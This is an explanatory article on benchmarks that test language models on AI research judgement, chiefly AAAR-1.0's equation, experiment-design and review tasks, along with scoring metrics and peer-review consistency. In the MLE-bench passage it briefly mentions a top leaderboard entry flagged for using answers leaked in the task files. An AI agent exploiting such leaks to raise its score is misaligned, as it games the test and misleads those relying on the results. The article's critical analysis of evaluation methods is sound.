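# Benchmarks of language models on expert AI research tasks: experiment design, review and research judgement

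## What counts as an expert research task, and how answers are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, used to compare AI systems and track them over time. Benchmarks of expert AI research tasks test language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the parts of AI research that normally need an experienced researcher. A model may have to check an equation against the paper around it, plan an experiment, find what is wrong with a paper or with a review of it, or pick the idea most worth trying. Researchers want to know which of these jobs they can hand over. Forecasters also want to know how close AI research is to full automation, for which there is no good direct measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that full automation would massively speed up AI progress.

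Benchmarks of expert research tasks are hard to build because the tasks rarely have an answer that everyone accepts. Two competent researchers can plan different experiments to test the same idea, and both plans can be good.

### The stages of a project

Most AI research is empirical. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Epoch AI's full report on the interviews divides the work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work.

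In a hypothetical project, a team notices that its model is bad at arithmetic and suspects the many repeated pages in the training data. That suspicion is the research question, and the method is a filter that deletes near-copies. The experiment plan sets out which models to train with and without the filter, which arithmetic tests to use, which older filters to compare against (the baselines), and how many times to repeat each run to distinguish a real effect from chance. A good plan usually also has an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Here the filter also makes the dataset smaller, so the team should train another model on data with the same number of pages deleted at random. The team then writes the code, trains the models and fixes whatever breaks. If arithmetic improves, the team has to interpret the result by working out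 whether the cause was removing repetition or the fact that most of the copies were junk. It then writes the paper and submits it for review. At a large conference, three or more researchers read the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses and score it. The authors reply, and a more senior reviewer called an area chair recommends acceptance or rejection.

In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide the research lifecycle into eight stages but note that it is not strictly linear, since a reviewer's objection can send researchers back to run more experiments.

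### Judgement and execution

In an execution task, such as coding the filter, someone has already decided what to do, and running the result often shows whether it succeeded. A judgement task requires deciding what is worth doing, as in thinking of the random deletion, or whether finished work supports its claims. Often no result exists yet to settle the question.

Owen's interviewees said that planning was vital but quick, and that coding and debugging took most of the time, even for senior people. A benchmark of execution can therefore cover most of a researcher's hours but miss the decisions that made the work worthwhile. The best-known early benchmarks measured mainly execution. *FML-bench* (2025) describes MLAgentBench as 13 machine-learning engineering tasks. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are language models that run programs and act over many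 steps, on 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to rebuild the results of 20 published papers from scratch. Judgement went largely untested until *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the first broad benchmark of judgement tasks. Epoch AI, which has listed over sixty separate tasks in AI research, warns against drawing trend lines through whatever is easiest to measure.

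The two are hard to separate in practice. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 requests from researchers' real working sessions with agents, including the half-finished files. One request was to repair a training program that had stopped working. Two attempts got training going again, but only one met all 20 items on the checklist. The other met 16 because it had changed how the program handled coordinates and computed its losses, departing from the paper the project was following, so the program no longer ran the right experiment. Kong and colleagues conclude from their survey that AI does best on structured tasks that something outside the model can check, and worst on those that need novelty and scientific judgement. That may be right as a broad tendency, but the models also struggled with execution in *ARE-bench*. Experiment design and execution were both among the three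 hardest of its seven stages for all seven models, and the strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement on only 66.2% of the tasks.

### Five kinds of answer key

An answer key is whatever a benchmark treats as correct. Keys for research tasks come from five main sources, and each produces its own kind of error.

The original paper is the most convenient standard for scoring a model's plan. The benchmark's makers show a model the paper's idea, hide the experiments, and compare the model's plan with what the researchers did. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, did this for 152 papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose for talks in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.29 for ideas (counting only its best idea for each paper), 0.36 for experiment plans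 and 0.65 for turning the researchers' findings into a paper. The low scores might mean that the agent had poor judgement, or that it took another reasonable route, because a paper records only one good plan. Lou and colleagues asked experts about experiments that models had proposed but the papers lacked, and the experts called a fair number of them necessary. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by using checklists that give credit for any valid solution, although somebody then has to decide what is valid.

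Some conferences publish their reviews, which provide expert comments and scores on thousands of papers at no extra cost. But reviewers write to help a committee decide, and they stop when they have said enough for that, so a model loses marks when it finds a real fault that no reviewer mentioned. Scores can also mislead when a benchmark uses them as proxy labels, which are related judgements used in place of direct ones. For example, a reviewer may give a sound paper a low score because it is dull.

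Direct expert labels remove that mismatch because experienced researchers answer the same question as the model. These labels are expensive, so the datasets tend to be small, and experts can misjudge work that nobody has carried out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a study in which experts' effectiveness ratings fell after people executed the ideas, by 1.88 points for AI-generated ideas and 0.05 for human ideas.

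Some benchmarks plant errors in sound work, so their makers know in advance where the fault is. Planted errors may differ from the mistakes researchers make, though, and they can be too easy to spot. Lou and colleagues had a language model write false versions of real equations, and some of these contained symbols that the original paper never defined, so a model could reject them without following the argument. If the original work already contained a mistake, the benchmark counts a correct report of it as a false alarm.

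Measured results come from running the experiment and are the best evidence of whether an idea works. However, they take computing time and hold for only one set-up, and the answers can leak to the agent. MLE-bench grades agents by measured accuracy on Kaggle's tasks, and its maintainers have listed several competitions in which the files given to the agent reveal the answers. The top entry on its leaderboard, from February 2026, won medals in 77.78% of competitions but is flagged for using such leaks. The best entries without a flag won medals in 61.33%.

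### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test asks a model to pick out the correct equations from a set of 20, of which 5 are correct and 15 have been altered. "Correct" is the positive answer. The model marks 8 equations as correct, and 4 of them are.

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right: 4 of 8, or 50%. Recall is the share of the truly positive items that it found: 4 of 5, or 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

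F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives about 62%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model cannot make up for dreadful precision with perfect recall. It is not proof against empty strategies, though. A program that calls all 20 equations correct has a precision of 25% and a recall of 100%, hence an F1 of 40% with no reasoning at all. The false-positive rate catches this, since it gives the share of negative cases that the model wrongly marks as positive: 4 of 15 (27%) for the model, and 100% for the program.

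The scores depend heavily on which answer counts as positive. If the task is to find the altered equations, the same model with the same answers has marked 12 equations as altered, 11 of them correctly. Its precision becomes 92%, recall 73% and F1 81%.

### Judges, rubrics, contamination and expert baselines

Experiment plans are free text, so they can't be scored against a true-or-false answer key. Human experts can grade them, but Starace and colleagues found that experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a paper. Most benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answer, and many give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. The rubrics in PaperBench, which its makers wrote with an author of each paper, together have 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria at their lowest level. Each higher-level criterion's score is a weighted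 average of the scores directly below it, and the top-level score is the score for the paper.

Model judges also need testing. The best one that Starace and colleagues built reached an F1 of 0.83 against the verdicts of human graders. Si and colleagues broke each original paper into checklist items, had a model mark each item as present, partly present or absent, and compared the totals with human ratings of 20 examples. The rank correlation, for which 1 means an identical ordering, was 0.70 for ideas, 0.64 for experiment plans and 0.68 for papers, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for models that judged without a checklist. The sample is small, and the checklist used the weights that agreed best with human ratings, so its advantage may be somewhat overstated.

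A score also depends on what the rubric leaves out. Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench, grades code by reading it and never runs it. Lin and colleagues note that the developer Qwen reports 93.0% on this version for its model Qwen3.8-Max, but that score doesn't show whether the code would reproduce any results. The rule for adding up points can also change the gaps between models. In ARE-bench, the seven models' scores span 13.1 points when measured by the share of checklist items met, but 40.4 points when measured by the share of tasks on which every item is met.

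Contamination is the presence of test papers or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer it appears to work out. Si and colleagues guarded against this by testing a model whose training data ended before the test papers came out. As a result, the model they tested was much older than two of the models they tried as judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Chan and colleagues forbade agents to write predictions from memory and disqualified code that was too similar to solutions already posted on Kaggle.

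An expert baseline is the score that human experts reach on the same task under stated conditions, and it helps readers interpret a model's score. On three of the PaperBench papers, machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1, a leading model when the benchmark appeared in early 2025. The conditions affect this comparison, since the human figure is the best of three attempts. Chan and colleagues used Kaggle's leaderboards as their baseline, and the best agent of 2024 earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. They note that agents could use newer techniques than many of the human entrants could.

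### How far experts agree

Several of these keys rest on reviewers' opinions, and the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, have twice measured how stable those opinions are. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two committees, and had both decide on each of these papers independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

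Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other had accepted. The overall figure looks better because most submissions are rejected, and the many shared rejections hide how little the committees agreed about which papers were good.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold. They duplicated a tenth of the submissions and sent the copies to separate committees, whose members did not know of the experiment. Of 882 papers, 203 (23.0%) got opposite recommendations, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a share *p* of papers at random would disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, or 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than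 that.

Some of the disagreement is mild. In a survey of senior reviewers whose committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers gave a borderline paper as the reason. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a narrow rejection by one committee and a narrow acceptance by the other count as agreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The experiment was also flawed because some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising.

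Cortes and Lawrence attribute the noise in review scores to individual opinion. They model each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, how generous or harsh the reviewer usually is, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. After they remove the effect of generosity or harshness, the shared quality and the reviewer's own view account for almost equal amounts of the variation (1.28 and 1.27).

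If a benchmark used one 2021 committee's decisions as the answer key, the other committee would match it on 77% of papers. A program that rejects every paper would also score about 77%. With acceptance as the positive answer, the program's F1 is zero, but the expert committee's is only about 49%.

More reviewers per paper make an answer key built from their opinions more consistent, with diminishing returns, but cannot ensure that it is correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers by their number of references. They also compared reviewers' scores with later citations, which is a crude check on correctness but a suggestive one. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers and a weak correlation (0.22) among rejected papers. Reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at predicting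 which strong papers would matter. If that holds beyond one conference, the key deserves more trust when it identifies a paper's faults than when it predicts the paper's importance.

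## Checking equations and designing experiments: AAAR-1.0

Eighteen researchers, led from Pennsylvania State University, released AAAR-1.0 in October 2024 and presented a revised version in July 2025 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. In their talk slides, *AAAR*, Lou and colleagues call the kind of judgement they wanted to test "research science", in which personal taste strongly influences any verdict.

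The benchmark has four tasks. In EquationInference a model has to tell correct equations from false ones. In ExperimentDesign it plans the experiments for a paper after reading only the part that comes before them. In PaperWeakness it lists a paper's faults, as a reviewer would, and in ReviewCritique it spots unreliable statements in other people's reviews, as an area chair would. Lou and colleagues gave each task a single input and output because it is hard to tell where a model went wrong in a long chain of steps. As a result, nobody runs the experiments that the models propose.

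The answer key for EquationInference is based on planted errors, and the key for ExperimentDesign is based on experts' summaries of the original papers. Neither key uses reviewers' opinions. The team changed how it scored both tasks between the 2024 and 2025 versions, and the changes greatly affect what the scores seem to show.

### From 1,762 papers to 1,049 equations

A reader checking an equation has to follow the algorithm in the surrounding text and remember what every symbol means. Lou and colleagues thought writing a missing equation would be too hard for models, so they tested whether models could recognise the right one.

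AAAR-1.0 takes its equations from conference papers accepted between 2019 and 2023 in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of research on language processing. The team could download the LaTeX source, the code used to typeset a paper, for 1,762 of them. The source preserves equations exactly, whereas software that reads PDFs tends to garble them. The team randomly selected up to three equations from each of these papers, 3,877 in all, and treated them as correct because the papers had passed peer review.

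OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote the false versions. The prompt gave GPT-4 the text on either side of a deleted equation and instructed it to recover the equation. The team repeated this, with a setting that makes the output more varied, until it had three different equations to set against each original. The "planted errors" are therefore GPT-4's attempts at the right answer. They are probably subtler than deliberate mistakes would be, since a capable model produced each one as its answer. But an equation that differs from the original may also be right.

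In the first of two rounds of filtering, GPT-4 looked for false equations that did not fit the paper, for instance because they used symbols the paper never defined. The team dropped a set only when GPT-4 had flagged all three of its false equations, so a set with two obviously false equations and one plausible one could remain. The prompt also contained the equation without the text around it, which would make undefined symbols hard to catch. Even so, this filter removed 2,428 sets and left 1,449.

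Five senior PhD students with AI research experience then checked the remaining sets by hand. At least two students reviewed each set, and the team kept it only if all its reviewers agreed. This removed another 400 sets and left 1,049 true equations from 869 papers, along with 3,147 false ones.

The students had to check whether all four equations were grammatical and whether only one answer was correct after LaTeX had compiled the code into formulas. The second check mattered because different code can produce the same formula. In the *AAAR* slides, a false equation counts as "truly negative" if it looks different from the original once compiled.

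An equation can look different from the correct one without being wrong. For example, log(*a*/*b*) and log *a* − log *b* look different but have the same value. Summing a training loss over examples gives a different value from averaging it, but on a fixed dataset both losses have the same best model, and the text around the equation may not show which one the paper used. A careful student might have caught such cases, since the question asked for a single correct answer, but that takes a derivation, sometimes a long one, rather than just a comparison of two compiled formulas.

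Suppose a tenth of the equations labelled false were in fact right. A perfect checker would then accept the 1,049 originals and about 315 others, giving it a recall of 100%, a precision of 77% and an F1 of about 87%. Errors in the key on that scale would lower a perfect checker's score, but they couldn't explain scores below 50%.

### Equation scores and the cost of saying yes

In the 2025 version a model sees one candidate equation with up to 1,000 words of the paper on each side, and answers "Correct" or "Wrong". "Correct" is the positive answer. A quarter of the candidates are correct, as in the earlier example of 20 equations, so a program that always answers "correct" again has an F1 of 40%. A program that flips a coin has the same precision, 25%, because a quarter of whatever it accepts will be correct, but it finds only half of the true equations:

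F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 33%.

More generally, a program that accepts a random share *q* of the equations has an expected F1 of about 0.5*q* / (0.25 + *q*). This rises with *q* and reaches its maximum of 40% when the program accepts every equation. The 40% that the slides label the "random baseline" is therefore the highest expected F1 from blind guessing.

The best model was o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025 that reasons before it answers, with an F1 of 47.98%. Lou and colleagues report that recall was generally high and precision low, and they suspect that the models accepted most equations without reasoning over the paper. The score is consistent with this, since a model that accepted 80% of the true equations and about half of the false ones would have a precision of 34% and an F1 of 48%. Such a model would give very little protection to anyone using it to check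 a draft, because it would miss about half of the false equations.

The 2024 version used the same 1,049 sets as multiple-choice questions, with all four equations shown together. When a model must pick exactly one of four, its precision, recall and F1 all equal its accuracy, so it makes sense to compare the two formats if we account for their different scores for guessing.

| Model or strategy | One equation at a time, F1 (2025) | Choice of four, accuracy (2024) |
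|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 47.98% | (released later) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.74% | 34.31% |
| o1 | 46.35% | 59.49% (o1-preview) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 40.90% | 37.08% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 33.08% | 38.13% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 31.22% | 35.93% |
| Always "correct" | 40.00% | |
| Random answers | 33.33% | 25.00% |

The open-weight models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were clearly better than chance at choosing among four equations, but no better than chance at judging one equation alone. Apparently they could pick the most natural-looking of several candidates but couldn't reliably tell whether a given candidate was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best multiple-choice score, 61.10%, which looks far more impressive than 48%.

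A reviewer meets one equation at a time, so the later format is closer to the real job. Multiple choice may also have partly revealed the answers. Three of the four options came from GPT-4 and one from the paper, and the human equations were longer on average (55 characters against 48). The longest human equation had 1,039 characters and the longest false one 306. A model could use such differences in style to choose an answer without understanding any mathematics. Some models also struggled with the multiple-choice format itself. Gemma 2-27B scored 3.24%, far worse than guessing, and Lou and colleagues attribute such scores to some open models losing track of the task in the long input and copying LaTeX from it instead of choosing a letter.

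The effect of context also changed with the format. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo improved with more context, up to about 1,000 words on each side of the equation. Llama stopped benefiting after 300 words, and Qwen got worse. With single equations, according to the *AAAR* slides, the right amount of context helped some open models but did little for the strong closed ones. A model that checks an equation against the definitions around it should do worse without them.

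The prompt asked for a verdict without any explanation, which probably lowered the scores of models like Gemini 1.5 Pro because they had no room to work through the algebra. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini generate hidden reasoning before they answer, which should have given them a large advantage, but o3-mini beat Gemini by only 1.24 points.

EquationInference also doesn't measure whether a model can find one bad equation in an otherwise sound paper. Later tests of AI reviewers check for this by planting mathematical errors in whole papers.

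### Ten researchers write a key

For ExperimentDesign, Lou and colleagues collected more than 10,000 AI papers from well-known conferences between 2018 and 2023 and recruited ten annotators. Each had to be a senior PhD student with more than four years of experience in AI research, at least one peer-reviewed publication at a leading venue, and a record of frequent reviewing for conferences. The annotators bid for the papers that interested them, as reviewers do at large conferences, and each received ten. Bidding meant that they worked on subjects they knew, but also that the 100 papers are not a random sample of AI research.

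An annotator read the whole paper and highlighted the passages on its key experiments, leaving out minor ones such as supplementary analyses in an appendix. The annotator also described each key experiment and explained why the researchers ran it.

A different expert then checked whether the list included all the key experiments, whether each summary contained the important information, and whether each explanation was reasonable. The reviewer left comments, and the annotator either revised the entry or wrote a rebuttal, until the two agreed. The finished lists contain an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, ranging from 2 to 13.

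One list has seven entries and is for the paper that introduced MetaMath, a set of rewritten mathematics questions for training language models. The entries include a comparison of models of different sizes after training on the new data, an ablation study of the ways of rewriting questions, and a check on whether wrong answers in the data do harm.

The model under test receives the text before the first experiment, from which GPT-4 has deleted any sentence that revealed an experiment (about 9.8% of sentences). The model is prompted to imagine that it wrote the paper and to "recover the deleted experiments". The available text averaged 4,288 words, but closed models received at most 3,000 and open models at most 2,000, so most models planned experiments for a method they had only partly read about. The unequal limits also favoured the closed models.

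### Scoring a plan by entailment

Two people can describe the same experiment in entirely different words, so matching a model's list to the experts' list requires some measure of meaning. The 2025 version uses an LLM judge, GPT-4o, to decide whether an experiment on one list is entailed by the other list, which means that a reader could infer it from what that list contains. Let *P* be the model's list of *m* experiments and *G* the experts' list of *n*. Write *e*(*x*, *L*) = 1 if the judge decides that experiment *x* follows from list *L*, and 0 if not. Then

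entailment precision = [*e*(*p*₁, *G*) + … + *e*(*p*ₘ, *G*)] / *m*,

entailment recall = [*e*(*g*₁, *P*) + … + *e*(*g*ₙ, *P*)] / *n*,

and F1 is their harmonic mean as usual.

Take the hypothetical team that wants to filter repeated pages out of its training data. Suppose its paper reports four experiments:

1. train models with and without the filter and test their arithmetic;
2. compare the filter with older filters;
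3. train on data with the same number of pages deleted at random;
4. repeat the comparison with a larger model.

A language model reads the introduction and proposes five:

- A. test arithmetic after training with and without the filter;
- B. compare the filter with two older filters and with random deletion;
- C. check whether filtering harms performance on general language tasks;
- D. measure how long the filter takes to run;
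- E. vary how similar two pages must be before the filter deletes one.

A judge should find A and B in the paper's list but no match for C, D or E, so precision is 2/5, or 40%. Proposal A covers experiment 1, and B covers experiments 2 and 3, but no proposal covers experiment 4, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.75 / 1.15, or about 52%. There are two matches for precision and three for recall because a single proposal can cover several of the experts' entries.

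Under this measure, a vague proposal such as "evaluate the method on standard tests" will nearly always count toward precision, because it follows from almost anything. It does much less for recall, because nobody can infer a particular experiment from it. A model that proposes two generic experiments can therefore get good precision and very low recall.

The 2024 version measured similarity instead. Lou and colleagues used SentenceBERT, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to compare each proposed experiment with the most similar one on the experts' list, and each experiment on the experts' list with the most similar proposal. This method gives partial credit for being on the right topic. Five sentences picked at random from the paper's own opening scored an F1 of 21%, and GPT-4o scored 53.00%. Under entailment, GPT-4o's F1 on the same 100 papers was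 25.03%. The drop came from the change in scoring, and half of the earlier score seems to have been credit for being on the right topic.

### What the models proposed

The best model's F1 was only about 30%. Lou and colleagues found that all the models missed many of the papers' experiments and proposed many that the papers did not contain.

Models with similar F1 scores could differ widely in precision and recall. GPT-4o had an F1 of 25.03%, with a precision of 22.25% and a recall of 36.59%. InternVL2-26B, a smaller open model that can also read images, had an F1 of 24.26%, with a precision of 39.50% and a recall of 14.91%. The average key lists 5.7 experiments, so GPT-4o proposed perhaps nine or ten and found about two of those on the key, while InternVL2 proposed perhaps two and found about one. These are rough estimates from averages, but GPT-4o's plans would surely have been more useful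 to a researcher, who can cross out a bad suggestion more easily than think of a missing one.

That depends on whether GPT-4o's extra suggestions were any good. In 2024 Lou and colleagues said the models' experiments were more diverse than the human ones, but that many were trivial, impractical or irrelevant. For the 2025 version, two senior PhD students graded each unmatched experiment for 15 papers, and a third student settled disagreements. They judged many of these experiments necessary, even though each had counted against the model's precision.

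The published examples show how varied the unmatched experiments were. For a paper that showed language models failing to correct their own reasoning, one model suggested visualising the network's internal representations, which would suit nearly any paper on neural networks. The graders gave that suggestion a C. They gave a B to a suggestion to test how sensitive MetaMath was to the phrasing of questions.

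In the example that got an A, the paper introduced WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia against evidence. A model proposed to "assess model performance on WiCE without fine-tuning", meaning without further training on the new data. The second entry on the experts' list is also to test existing models on the dataset without fine-tuning. The two experiments differ at most in their stated purpose, but the model apparently got no credit for the match. If the judge missed many such matches, the low scores are partly due to the judge's errors, and some of the "novel" experiments were not novel. One case can't show how often this happened. GPT-4o was also both the judge and one of the models tested, which could bias the results if judges prefer phrasing like their own.

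When Lou and colleagues varied the input from 100 to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the models' plans improved up to about 5,000 tokens and then stopped improving. Once a model has read what the method is, the rest of the text seems to add little.

Figures helped even less. Adding the papers' figures raised GPT-4o's F1 from 25.03% to 25.39%, as a gain in precision offset a loss in recall. On 100 papers that difference is surely noise. InternVL2's F1 fell from 24.26% to 15.04% with figures, although it received only two per paper, picked at random. Lou and colleagues suggest that figures take up a lot of a model's input and mostly repeat what the text explains. InternVL2's drop looks more like the result of poor image processing. Neither result shows that figures would be useless to a planner who could read them well.

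### Explaining why an experiment is needed

After planning the experiments, the model has to explain why each is needed. Lou and colleagues gave every model the experts' own list of experiments for this step, so that a bad plan would not also spoil the explanations. They then used SentenceBERT again to measure how similar in meaning each explanation was to the expert's.

AAAR-1.0 also reports ROUGE, an old measure that counts shared words, but the results were misleading. On one form of ROUGE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18.75%, below both a program that repeated the experiment in place of an explanation (22.06%) and the small open model Mistral-7B (30.20%). Open models tended to paraphrase the experiment, which produced many shared words but little explanation. On the similarity measure, Claude scored 53.03%, Mistral 50.18% and copying 40.32%.

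The models differed far more in human evaluation. Five annotators read explanations from five models for 20 papers, without knowing which model wrote each one, and marked each explanation as acceptable or not.

| Model | Similarity to the expert's explanation | Explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 58.55% | 76.14% |
| GPT-4o | 54.79% | 69.72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.03% | 61.46% |
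| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.87% | 55.07% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 50.05% | 22.93% |

The similarity scores and the human verdicts rank the models in the same order, which Lou and colleagues take as evidence that the similarity measure works. It probably does for ranking models, though five models are few, but it is a poor guide for anything else. Llama is only 2.8 points behind Gemini in similarity, but annotators accepted fewer than half as many of its explanations. The ranking also depends somewhat on how the experiments are presented. In the scores above, models explained experiments one at a time. When they saw the whole list at once, the five closed models improved by between 1.9 and 6.1 points, and Claude moved ahead of GPT-4o, so the order no longer matched the human verdicts. The improvement makes sense because researchers often run one experiment to answer a question left by another.

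These acceptance rates are much higher than the scores for planning. The best models of 2024 seem to have been able to give good reasons for someone else's experiments, but not to choose which experiments to run. The comparison is loose, however, because annotators accepted any reasonable explanation, while plans were scored only on how well they agreed with the paper.

Models explained experiments about as well when given almost none of the paper as when given all the text before the experiments. This disappointed Lou and colleagues, who had hoped that models would draw on an understanding of the work. They conclude that a considerable gap remains between models and people in grasping why researchers do things. But the task may have been too easy to require context, because many entries on the experts' lists already state their purpose. One entry from the MetaMath list, for example, is "Analyze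 whether wrong answers generated in data augmentation can harm the performance", and the reason for doing that is fairly clear without the paper.

### Is one paper's plan a fair key?

There is a reasonable case for using the paper's own experiments as the reference. They convinced reviewers at a good conference, and two experts agreed on which were central after annotators had left out the minor ones. If a model's plan proposes a new filter but doesn't compare it with existing filters, the plan is flawed, and low recall will show this.

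The two experts' agreement, however, was mainly about how to describe the paper. AAAR-1.0 did not ask a second group of researchers to plan experiments from the same introduction, which would have shown how much competent people differ. The results include a baseline for copying the input but none for human experts, so it is impossible to say whether an F1 of 30% is poor. The models would be close to experts who scored 45% from the same truncated text, but far behind experts who scored 80%.

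The answer key is stricter because it comes from finished papers, which include experiments that the team added after seeing its first results or because a reviewer demanded them. Nobody could have predicted all of these from the introduction, so a model's failure to do so does not show bad judgement.

The objection therefore applies much more strongly to precision than to recall. If the model's plan omits an experiment that the paper includes, that is some evidence of a gap in the plan. But a proposed experiment's absence from the paper is hardly evidence against the proposal, as the expert check of the 15 papers confirmed. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which hides this difference. A fairer evaluation might report recall against the paper and have experts judge the extra proposals, though this is slow and expensive. SCOPE, a later benchmark, scores plans in finer detail.

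Two other benchmarks from 2025 use published papers in a similar way. *FrontierScience Bench* (2025) removed the methodology sections from 88 papers and had models predict them. To make the judging fairer, it used several LLM judges with majority voting, excluded models from judging themselves, and checked the judges' scores against human ones. These steps address bias in the judges, but the answer key is still the paper's own method, so impartial judges will still mark down a good method that the paper didn't use.

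*EXP-Bench* (2025) gives agents a research question, a general description of the method and some starter code, and requires them to design, program and run the experiment. Agents scored between 20% and 35% on individual aspects such as the correctness of the design or the code, but produced a complete experiment that ran successfully in only 0.5% of cases. The extra information leaves fewer reasonable plans, which makes the original paper a better answer key, but it also removes some of the judgement that ExperimentDesign was meant to test. Any benchmark that uses a finished paper as its answer key faces this trade-off.

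### Leakage, sample size and the age of the scores

One of the two limitations Lou and colleagues state is that all the papers were public, so models may have seen them in training. For such models, the scores are best read as an upper bound. This is a real risk because the equations come from papers of 2019 to 2023 and the experiment plans from papers of 2018 to 2023, while most of the models date from 2024. But contamination would normally raise scores, and these were low anyway, so the models could not make much use of whatever they had seen.

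The other limitation is sample size. ExperimentDesign has only 100 papers, and results can vary even between repeated runs. The team ran each model three times and reported the median, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but not the effect of which papers were chosen. If F1 had a standard deviation of 20 points across papers, which is a plausible guess, the average over 100 papers would have a standard error of 2 points. A gap of a point or two between models would then be weak evidence of a real difference.

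The scores are also from old models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, so they don't show what current AI can do. Lou and colleagues used "1.0" to mark the start of a series, and planned larger datasets and more varied tasks for AAAR-2.0. In October 2025 their project page still gave 47.98% as the best result on equations. In April 2026 their code repository covered only version 1.0, and included scripts for running both forms of the equation test on newer models.

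## Listing a paper's weaknesses and spotting faulty reviews: AAAR-1.0 and ReviewCritique

The other two tasks in AAAR-1.0 come from peer review. The answer key for PaperWeakness is what the paper's reviewers wrote, so the task treats their comments as correct. Reviewers are often wrong, which is why ReviewCritique exists. Its answer key comes from experts who checked each sentence of the reviews against the paper.

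### A key made of reviewers' sentences

Lou and colleagues took the papers from ICLR 2023, because ICLR publishes rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. From 3,779 submissions they sampled 500 accepted and 500 rejected papers, spread evenly over the conference's 13 subject tracks. They instructed GPT-4 to extract the weaknesses from each review in the reviewer's exact words. They checked 200 of these extractions by hand and found that GPT-4 had missed at most 1% of the weaknesses. They dropped the few papers whose reviews listed no weaknesses, which left 993. The average paper has 3.8 reviewers, who list an average of 4.8 weaknesses each.

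Reviewers' lists vary in length and seriousness. For one paper in the published examples, a reviewer's only complaint was that "The writing is not on par with the idea." Another reviewer listed four weaknesses, the first being that older methods consistently beat the new one, which undermined the paper's central hypothesis. The scoring gives every reviewer equal weight, so the remark about the writing counts four times as much toward recall as the objection that could justify rejecting the paper.

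### Scoring one list against several

Lou and colleagues did not use an LLM judge here, partly because of the cost. They also kept the reviewers' lists separate, since merging them would hide the different perspectives. Let *M*(*x*, *L*) be the highest similarity in meaning, according to SentenceBERT, between a comment *x* and any comment on the list *L*. A paper has *r* reviewers with lists *G*₁ to *G*ᵣ, and the model's list is *P*. Each comment *p* on the model's list then scores

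[*M*(*p*, *G*₁) + … + *M*(*p*, *G*ᵣ)] / *r*,

and precision is the average over the model's comments. For recall, each reviewer's comment *g* scores *M*(*g*, *P*), averaged first over that reviewer's list and then over the reviewers. F1 is the harmonic mean as before, but these figures are average similarities and not shares of correct answers.

Suppose three people review the hypothetical paper on filtering repeated pages, and only one notices that it lacks the comparison with random deletion. If a model points out the same gap, its comment might have a similarity of 0.8 with that reviewer's list and 0.3 with each of the other two, for an average of 0.47. If a model writes "more experiments are needed", its comment might have a similarity of 0.45 with all three lists. The two comments get almost the same score, although only the first would help the researchers.

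### Why the scores are so close

The models date from 2024 and January 2025. The last column, ITF-IDF, measures how specific and varied the comments are.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | ITF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.03% | 43.80% | 40.77% | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 42.78% | 43.19% | 42.70% | 2.60 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 43.23% | 44.59% | 42.23% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-7B | 43.25% | 40.38% | 47.04% | 2.45 |
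| o3-mini | 46.33% | 42.00% | 51.99% | 5.85 |
| GPT-4o | 47.73% | 42.09% | 55.48% | 5.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.85% | 41.97% | 56.00% | 3.91 |
| o1-preview | 48.62% | 42.54% | 57.08% | 5.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.75% | 43.97% | 55.08% | 5.88 |
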